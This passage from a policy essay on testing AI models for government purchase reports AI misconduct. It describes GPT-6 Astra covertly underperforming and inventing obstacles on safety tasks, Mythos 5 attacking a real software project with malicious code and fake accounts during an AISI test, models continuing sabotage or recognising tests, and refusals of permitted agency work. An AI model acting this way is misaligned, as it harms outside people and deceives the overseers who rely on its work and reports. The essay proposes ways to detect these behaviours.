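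The benchmark then measures honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with its elicited belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts. A model that believes something false and repeats it under pressure is therefore inaccurate but honest.

MASK has more than 1,500 examples with six kinds of pressure, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Some prompts create a situation that encourages the model to lie about a widely documented fact. Others give it private facts and a reason to tell the user something else, test whether it stands by an earlier falsehood, or invite it to invent statistics. The last two kinds ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to write disinformation. These seem less relevant to a government buyer, because a user who requests disinformation isn't being deceived. The prompts with private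 facts are much closer to a situation in which an assistant misleads the caseworker using it.

MASK also separates lies from evasions. If a model answers honestly in 40 of 100 cases, evades in 35 and lies in 25, a vendor can accurately say that it is honest in 40% of cases or that it doesn't lie in 75%. A buyer should ask which figure the vendor is quoting.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a later experiment using MASK's method, in which about 83% of models yielded to pressure. This figure doesn't measure how often those models lied. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably more honest, and models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty, so an agency can't use an accuracy score to judge a model's honesty.

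The evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning makes models more honest is mixed. The same experiment found that stronger reasoning doesn't ensure honesty and may make deception more sophisticated, while *Think Before You Lie* (2026) has the subtitle *How Reasoning Leads to Honesty*. Researchers have also moved beyond single questions. *Four Bridges* (2026) measures how prone models are to deceive in a game with several agents. It cites another 2026 paper on how prone agents are to overclaim, a behavior closer to the false report about bank statements.

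All of this work depends on what researchers count as a belief. MASK infers a model's beliefs from what it says without pressure, so a model that told the same lie with and without pressure would look honest. A model may also treat a pressure prompt as a role to play, or recognize it as a test. An agency should treat the results as evidence of how a model behaves under particular pressures, not of its internal state.

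The housing agency could build a small version of its own. Testers take 100 files, remove the bank statements and set the search tool to return "file not found". They tell the assistant that the queue is long and that every draft must confirm a bank check. If the assistant reports that it checked the statements, it contradicts the error message it has just received. That is much better evidence of dishonesty than a log alone, though the assistant could still have overlooked the message. The testers then repeat the exercise without the pressure and compare how often the assistant falsely reports a check.

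If the assistant makes no false reports in 100 files, the true rate under these conditions could still be about 3%. The test also wouldn't catch covert underperformance, in which a model quietly does worse work than it could. But the test doesn't require access to the model's parameters, GSA's clause already lets agencies test for truthfulness, and OMB could request such a test in one sentence.

### What an accuracy score hides about guessing

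Acknowledging uncertainty is the part of truth-seeking that an agency can test most cheaply, but an ordinary accuracy score works against it. If a right answer earns one point, and wrong answers and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model can only gain by guessing. Now let a wrong answer cost *c* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if:

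*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer about eligibility does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

A tester can measure how readily a model guesses by looking only at the questions it fails to answer correctly. The guessing rate is the share of these that the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

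Two hypothetical models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly show how much that matters:

| | Guesses on 60% of the rest | Guesses on 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 240 | 20 |
| Declined | 160 | 380 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs three points | −120 | 540 |

An agency that looks only at accuracy would rate these two models equally, even though one would give applicants 12 times as many wrong answers as the other.

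A low guessing rate isn't enough to choose a model either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A high rate doesn't establish dishonesty, because the model may internally represent its wrong answers as very likely to be right. An agency that asks for both accuracy and guessing rates, measured on its own questions, would learn more about truth-seeking than from most system cards.

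### Can anyone measure political neutrality?

The usual test for political bias uses prompt pairs, a method both OMB and the Energy Department mention. A tester writes the same request twice and changes only the political side, for example by asking for the best case for a tax cut and then the best case against it. The tester compares how often the model refuses, how much it hedges and how well it argues. Outputs vary, so each request needs several runs. If the model refuses one side much more often across hundreds of pairs, the tester has found a real difference in treatment.

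That difference is a bias only if the two requests deserve the same answer. Trump's order gives three examples of ideological AI. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, a factual error that an answer key could catch. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups, which a paired test would reveal. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That is a moral judgment, and neither an answer key nor a paired test can establish the neutral response. The first two examples also involve image generation, and agencies need to apply the guidance to image generators only "where practicable", as Crowell & Moring noted.

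Neutrality can also conflict with truth-seeking. The Energy Department's clause prohibits a system from systematically disfavoring any "viewpoint". A model that correctly states how many people the Nazis murdered disfavors the viewpoint of Holocaust deniers. No sensible official would call that a violation, but officials must decide which other disputes are about facts and which are about viewpoints, and they will sometimes disagree along party lines.

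Supporters argue that a government shouldn't pay for a model that distorts facts to suit an ideology. The order presents this as the government's duty as a buyer and expresses reluctance to regulate models in the private market. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Because of that remark, and because DEI is the only dogma the order names, critics have reason to suspect that officials will look for bias in only one direction.

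Other critics support the goal but think the government is doing too little to enforce it. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) calls the principles great ones to aim for but objects that vendors evaluate themselves, using cards whose level of detail OMB never specifies. User complaints may also go only to the vendor. Hickok also argues that LLMs have no mechanism for determining what is factual. This is too strong, since a model can search for evidence and check a calculation, and a buyer can score its answers without knowing how it reached them. The objection to self-evaluation is more serious and doesn't depend on that claim.

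Hickok's main example is xAI's Grok. A coalition that includes Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned OMB that buying Grok violates the executive order. It cited outputs that promoted claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok wrote that the administration had imposed none as of March 2026. The examples don't show how the government's version of Grok behaves, and outsiders can't test it. But they involve historical facts, which an agency could check with an ordinary answer key without first agreeing on what political neutrality means.

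## Goal robustness, which almost no acceptance rule names

A model fails at goal robustness when it competently pursues the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions. An answer key is much less useful for catching this failure than for catching factual errors, such as wrong answers about history. None of the US rules on buying and testing AI described so far names goal robustness, and only a few phrases in them come close.

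### Competent at the wrong task

Goal robustness is different from robust accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse. Testers measure robust accuracy by giving a model harder inputs, such as handwritten forms or video shot in snow, and seeing how far its score falls. But a model can drift from its goal without its score falling. For example, the housing assistant that closed incomplete applications after a factory shut still drafted decisions as well as before.

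Good drafting and a short queue went together during the trial, so testers have to separate them to catch that failure. They could load 900 simulated applications at once, leave the function for closing cases switched on, and search the log for closures, then repeat the test with a short queue. If the assistant closes cases only when the queue is long, it has failed, even if its drafts are good.

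("Goal" is shorthand here. Nobody can read a model's goal off its parameters, so testers infer it from what the model does across different conditions.)

One form of goal failure is overreach, in which a model pursues its task by means that nobody authorized. Closing cases to shorten a queue is a mild example. Cheating on a test is another, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it in all of its evaluations of cyber capability, according to its summary of work published in July 2026. Cheating should also worry a buyer because it can earn a model a good score without the skill being tested.

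Testers can't detect covert underperformance from a low score alone, because a strong model that holds back can score the same as a weak one. They need to compare that score with the model's results on similar work where it has no apparent reason to hold back.

A planted objective is one that somebody trained into the model on purpose. It may take effect only after a secret trigger, like the backdoors that security testers look for, but it doesn't need one. Suppose someone has trained the housing assistant to favor one landlord's tenants, who make up 2% of applicants, and a third of those tenants don't qualify. The agency's 300 closed cases would include about six of these tenants, two of whom should be denied. If the assistant approves both, its accuracy drops by 0.7 percentage points, which nobody would notice. In October 2025, after working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute,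 AISI reported that planting faults through poisoned training data may be easier than researchers had believed.

### The nearest phrases in US rules

| Rule | Nearest wording | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's contract clause, on change notices | "behavioral constraints" | Contractors must report a change that weakens the constraints, but not a model that ignored them from the start |
| GSA's contract clause, on testing | "other factors determined by the Government" | Agencies may test goal robustness but don't have to |
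| OMB's memorandum M-25-21 | Testing for expected real-world outcomes | Applies only to high-impact uses, and only clearly covers outcomes that somebody expected |
| Energy Department's acquisition letter | "operational robustness" | Probably means that a system keeps working under strain, whether or not it keeps to its task |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | "emergent behavior" and counts of unintended tasks | Testers must look for both, but the manual sets no threshold and excludes generative AI |
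| Section 1512 of the FY2026 defense act | "corruption and unauthorized manipulation" | Covers attacks, not goals that a model picked up in ordinary training |

The defense manual goes furthest in addressing goal robustness. A tester who counted unintended tasks would have caught the assistant closing cases. The manual defines "emergent behavior", which sounds like a broader category, as something that arises when components interact, so an objective inside a single model might not qualify. The manual also excludes generative AI, so its best provisions don't apply to the models most capable of overreaching.

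GSA's "behavioral constraints" apply to language models, and a model that closed cases without permission would clearly breach one. But a constraint only limits what a model may do, so this wording doesn't cover covert underperformance. A model that abandons a working solution and submits a worse one hasn't exceeded any limit. Agencies could detect this only with an accuracy test that happened to include the conditions in which it occurs.

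### A model that quietly did less

OpenAI described such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had seen its model GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, which should have been equally hard, and described them either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

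OpenAI found that the drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and the company thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The model instead delivered weaker work without saying so, which leaves the user believing the problem was hard. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though the company did not find the exact cause.

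The experiment covered AI research, so it is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra holds back on benefits claims. But governments give models a lot of work that some people consider unethical, such as drafting eviction notices or planning deportations. An agency can't tell from a general accuracy score whether a model does this work as well as it does everything else.

### OpenAI's comparison as an acceptance test

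An agency could copy the design. It would run the same kind of item under two descriptions and ask whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. If the true completion rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent items needed under each description is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For rates of 10% and 16%, the formula gives about 490 items per description, or 980 in total. With 300 items per description, the agency would have only a 59% chance of detecting the gap. With 100, the chance is 24%, so a small pilot would probably find no significant difference.

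Graded items are often not independent, because several belong to the same task and a model that misunderstands the task fails them together. If each task has ten items whose results have a correlation of 0.3, the agency needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many items, or about 1,800 per description. Using the same items under both descriptions reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

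Choosing which descriptions to compare is harder. OpenAI had a lead because its staff had noticed odd behavior. A housing agency would have to guess whether the assistant might hold back on evictions, on fraud investigations or on applicants from some group. If it tried 20 unrelated comparisons at the 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a stricter level of 0.25% for each comparison would bring that chance back to about 5%, but would raise the number of items needed per description to about 930. Twenty comparisons would then take about 37,000 runs. Computers can do that quickly if every item has an answer key, but few agencies have that many reliable answers.

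A significant gap would show that the model's performance depends on how somebody describes the work. Testers would still have to read the transcripts to learn whether the model was holding back or had interpreted the description as changing what the task required.

### An attack on people outside the test

AISI studied a more dramatic failure that happened during its own testing. In July 2026 it was running a cyber evaluation in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Some of the agents went outside the simulation and acted against real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

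AISI's *Incident Report* says the test conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, so even a specialist institute took about three days to spot it. AISI counted 19 instances in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

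This was overreach, not a change of goal. Mythos 5 was still trying to retrieve the data, and it attacked an outsider because that looked like a way to do so, much as the housing assistant closed applications to shorten its queue.

AISI then replayed the situation in simulations to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

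The gap between what the model said and what it did is probably the most useful finding for a buyer. Mythos 5's answers suggest that a model can correctly say it needs a caseworker's approval to close an application, then close one without approval. Testers therefore need to give the assistant the chance to close an application without approval, rather than only asking whether it may.

They also shouldn't rely on one developer's test. In July, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. OpenAI then built a test of whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. But on September 28, AISI reported that in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other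 people depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Both results could be correct, since OpenAI and AISI put the models in different situations. A contracting officer who read only OpenAI's figures would conclude that the company had solved the problem, while one who read only AISI's would conclude that the problem had got worse.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, or might be. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look better behaved than it is. AISI's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

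Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never fails when it does. If it never suspected a test, 299 trials would give testers a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, only 4% of trials can reveal the failure. The observed failure rate then falls to 0.01 × 0.04, or 1 in 2,500, and testers need about 7,500 trials for the same 95% chance.

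| Share of trials in which the model suspects a test | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 299 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 96% | About 7,500 |
| 99% | About 30,000 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

The 96% figure measures suspicion, not whether suspicion changed the model's behavior. A model may consider that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway, in which case 299 trials are still enough. The calculation therefore gives the number of trials needed in a bad case, not an estimate of how Mythos 5.2 behaves.

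Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 attacked while reasoning that its targets were simulated, so it arguably would have been more careful if it had believed they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because the people in the original incident were real, the model's reasons for thinking otherwise were invalid, and a model that can make this mistake is dangerous even if it means well.

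AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differ over whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though it puts less of its reasoning into words. Its awareness could therefore be greater than its mentions suggest. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model early, concluded that this awareness made its tests less informative.

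More realistic tests are a better remedy than more trials. According to the table, cutting suspicion from 96% to 50% reduces the number of trials needed by more than 90%. But realism is hard to achieve. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite countermeasures, an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

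A government buyer has an advantage over a research institute here, because it has real work to give the model. The housing agency could run the assistant on live applications for a month while caseworkers decide every case as before. A block would record any attempt by the assistant to close an application and stop it from taking effect. The files, tools and queue would be real. The assistant might still notice that its closures never go through, but it would have far fewer clues that it was being tested than in a simulation.

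### What defense contractors might have to report

Besides testing for these failures, a government can learn about them from the developer, which often finds them first, as OpenAI did. A contract could require the developer to tell the buyer. GSA's seven-day notice clause covers only material changes, so it apparently doesn't require a contractor to report discovering that an unchanged model has been holding back on certain work all along.

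A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would come closer for the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main terms. The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to some further conditions. These companies would have to disclose:

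- their security practices, and who has access to a model's parameters and training;
- suspected material incidents, including theft of or sabotage to data or models;
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted autonomously without prompting or behaved in other "concerning" ways.

A company would certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying conduct by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue was material.

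The Mythos 5 incident would fit these terms easily if its developer were a covered contractor. Covert underperformance would probably count as "concerning" behavior, but a company could argue that it wasn't material. The bill wouldn't require anyone to look for such behavior, so a company that tests less would have less to report. The bill is mainly about insider threats. It is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, and Banks told Vincent that it would help the Pentagon "stop insider threats".

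The threshold would also exclude many sellers. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four frontier AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, which would meet the threshold if it applies to a contract's ceiling rather than the amount spent. An integrator with a $20 million contract for planning agents would fall below it, even if its agents were more likely to overreach than the model they run on.

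The proposal is not law. Section 1634 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), covers "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance" for large AI contractors. On Fox, Banks described his reporting measure as part of the annual defense act, so the measure and section 1634 are probably versions of the same text. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9 on June 12, according to MeriTalk, but the full Senate had not taken it up by September. Federal News Network's *The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government* (2026) quoted an expectation on November 3 that work on the act would start "almost immediately".

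In June, Representative Ronny Jackson offered a much weaker proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would have the Pentagon write nonbinding guidance for contractors on insider threats, but it contains no duty to report how a model behaves. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment, but negotiators who wanted to drop the reporting duty could use it as an alternative.

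Gillibrand has also introduced a broader bill of her own, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). Frontier AI contractors would have to report "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deceptive behavior, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action". The bill would also require tests of performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, suitability and resilience before the military could deploy AI for purposes such as lethal targeting. That list omits the behaviors that contractors would have to report, although a broad reading of "reliability" might include them. The bill was introduced on June 2 and went to the Armed Services Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026).

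### Are these tests good enough to decide a purchase?

A contracting officer could reasonably object that tests of goal robustness are too immature to decide a purchase. A vendor that loses a large order because of a test will want to know that the test measures something real and that another tester would get the same result. OpenAI's and AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra point in opposite directions, and models recognize many of the tests. Some testers also get far less time than before to study a model ahead of its release, while its capabilities become harder to measure, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

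AISI acknowledges limits in its own methods. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage research and found no confirmed case, but they treated evaluation awareness as a limit on that result. In a later round, the testers checked whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. AISI cautioned that its techniques "remain in development" and cover only some kinds of misbehavior. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report based partly on 25 expert interviews, examines how audits before deployment could lose their value as models advance.

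All this is a good argument against a fixed pass mark. Nobody knows whether a model that scores 3%, or even 0%, on AISI's sabotage test is safe for a housing office to use. A required score would also give developers a reason to train for that test, and officials might treat a pass as proof that a model will keep to its task.

It is a much weaker argument against running the tests at all. Agencies already rely on imperfect tests. A sample of 300 closed cases can't reliably detect a two-point fall in accuracy, and a security review doesn't cover the answers, yet nobody proposes to buy software without them. Some tests of overreach are also less speculative than the research behind them. Testers can count how often an assistant closes applications without permission if they have a log and a clear rule about who may close applications, even without a theory of the model's goals.

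The agency also learns more from a failed test than from a passed one, which helps it as a buyer. If the assistant closes no cases in 300 runs, the agency has learned fairly little, because the assistant may have recognized the test or the testers may have tried the wrong conditions. The agency would learn a great deal from nine closed cases, even if the testing method is immature. It could then remove the assistant's access to the closing function, ask the vendor for an explanation and test again, without having to decide what the model's goal really was.

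The objection is strongest for covert underperformance. An agency can't fix it by removing a permission, since the model is failing to do something it should do. The comparison needs hundreds of items, and the agency has to guess which kinds of work to compare. For now, it makes more sense to ask the developer to run such comparisons and hand over the results, including unfavorable ones. The developer has the staff, the transcripts and access to earlier versions. OMB's optional disclosures already include a vendor's own evaluation results, so an agency could ask for these in its next solicitation.

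## Refusals and the demand for "any lawful use"

OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra quietly did badly. After a refusal, the user at least knows that the work isn't done. But a government that has paid for a model may want to know why it refused. The refusal could be a defect, a breach of contract or a safeguard working as intended, depending on where the limit came from and what the supplier promised in the contract.

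### Where a limit comes from

The housing assistant could run into limits from four sources:

| Source | How the limit works | Example | What a refusal would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Binds officials whether or not the model knows it | A supervisor wants every applicant of one nationality denied | A safeguard working |
| Vendor's usage policy | The agency promises not to use the model in certain ways | The contract bars tracking tenants' political activity | Often there is none, because a promise doesn't stop software |
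| Model's training | The model declines by itself | The assistant won't summarize a domestic violence file because of its violent details | A defect, and a breach if the contract promised this work |
| Agency's own rules | Instructions or permissions stop the model | The assistant won't close an application because only caseworkers may | A safeguard working |

A developer can train a model to follow its usage policy, but the policy and the model's behavior don't always match. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the limits on Anthropic's model Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version has trained-in limits, safeguards that can intervene during use, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic has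 no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for the Pentagon.

In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's model declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The refusals were a defect for the CDC, and a trial with the agency's own prompts would probably have found them.

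### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

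In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If he refused, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

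Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Treasury, Veterans Affairs and other departments cut off access within days. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. But the next day the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

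Some of the reasons in Anthropic's emails were about reliability. The company didn't think Claude could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended when used for surveillance. Other reasons were about values and the law. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that dropping the limits would contradict the company's reasons for existing.

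Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also objected that the company had become hostile in the press and had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

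### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures challenged in her court on March 26. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

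| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 (2 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Anthropic's conduct | Openly insisting on contract terms isn't sabotage | Shaping what Claude will do counts, whatever the motive |
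| Free speech | The government retaliated against protected speech | The department acted over a contract term, not speech |
| Result | Anthropic wins on most claims | Claude stays out of the department's supply chain |

Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case. Anthropic argues that the court's ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it.

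The courts also gave different weight to what Anthropic can do to a model that is already in use. Undisputed evidence before Lin showed that once the department has deployed a version of Claude, Anthropic can't access, change or shut it down. By the end of that case, the government had stopped relying on the possibility of a remote shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that risk was enough, because the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". It also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

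An alternative to a ban is to test each new version. According to Lin's order, cloud providers and the department already do this for Claude, using prompts that mimic real work and comparing the answers with baselines and human responses. The government did not explain in the record why such tests would miss a hidden change. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

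The department could have made a better case against relying on tests, though it would apply to every vendor. A refusal that appears only in one rare kind of operation could be as hard to find as a backdoor, and a model might quietly do worse work instead of refusing, as GPT-6 Astra did. In Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao calls the technology "a fundamental black box", which is equally true of the models that would replace Claude. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than other such models.

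### What other vendors accepted

In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight other companies on terms that allow "lawful operational use" of their AI. Under these terms, the law is the outer limit on what the department may do with the products, but a company can still deliver a model that declines to help with a use its contract permits.

OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" in February. Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with OpenAI, called it "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Testers could help settle the question by making the same borderline requests with the layer on and off. If the answers didn't change, that would support his opinion.

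### GSA's ban on refusals

GSA's March draft would have applied a similar rule to civilian purchases. It would have required contractors to license their AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The draft also stated that a system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the contractor's or its supplier's "discretionary policies".

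The draft would not have required contractors to retrain a model. They could have switched off a filter or rewritten the standing instructions, but many refusals come from training. If the housing assistant still refused to summarize domestic violence files however its instructions were changed, the contractor would apparently have been in breach, yet would have had no duty to retrain the model, which was the only fix that might work. The word "discretionary" left room to refuse unlawful requests, but the draft's critics could reasonably have asked who decides whether a refusal follows the law or the vendor's reading of it.

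In June GSA narrowed the license to the "specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. The narrower license suits acceptance testing much better, since an agency can test a model for a defined job but not for every lawful purpose. Venable's summary of the June changes doesn't mention the no-refusal sentence.

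It is unclear whether either term remains in the clause that became mandatory on October 19. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that GSA made changes some industry groups had requested, so a return to the broad March license seems unlikely. Agencies may not need a ban on refusals, because the final clause lets them suspend a model at any time, which gives a vendor a strong reason to fix refusals that annoy its customer.

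### Should elected governments set the limits?

AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The law leaves open many choices about how to use AI, and somebody has to make them.
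2. In a democracy, officials who answer to voters should make those choices.
3. A vendor that restricts lawful uses makes some of them instead.
4. A vendor that sells to the government should therefore permit every lawful use, and its model shouldn't refuse one.

Few people would deny that elected governments should decide how to fight wars, but a vendor that declines to sell its product for one purpose may not be making that decision for them. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one. Lin also accepted that the department may choose its own supplier. A restriction works like a veto only if the government can't replace the product in time, which can happen. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and a commander in the middle of an operation may have only minutes.

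The conclusion about refusals also assumes that whoever types a request speaks for the elected government. That will often be false, because more than a million people use GenAI.mil.

A supervisor might unlawfully order the housing assistant to deny everyone of one nationality. "Any lawful use" doesn't cover that order, so the government loses no permitted use if the assistant refuses. But the phrase doesn't require the assistant to refuse, or anyone to check whether it does. A caseworker given the same order might object, resign or call the inspector general, while an assistant that complies could write the denials before anyone else knew about the order.

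Orders of unclear legality are harder to handle. Suppose an agency buys location data from a commercial broker and asks a model to work out which Americans attend which places of worship. Lawyers could disagree for years about whether this is legal. Under an "any lawful use" term, the agency's own lawyers decide first, and a court may never consider the question. A model that refused every contested request would put its own legal judgment, or its developer's, ahead of theirs, but a model that always complied could build millions of profiles before a judge ruled on whether they were legal. A sensible compromise would be for the model to flag the problem and wait for a named lawyer to approve the work, so that an accountable person makes and records the decision.

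A lawful order can also call for a use that nobody has tested. For example, a commander might ask an assistant accepted for supply planning to choose targets. The democratic argument largely doesn't apply here, because an official can have every right to take a risk and still misjudge its size. The military may doubt Anthropic's warning that Claude couldn't reliably handle autonomous warfare, but the sensible response is to test Claude for that use before relying on it. The Pentagon's manual for AI tests excludes generative AI, so for a language model the vendor's warning may be some of the best evidence available.

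### Models that refuse to break the law

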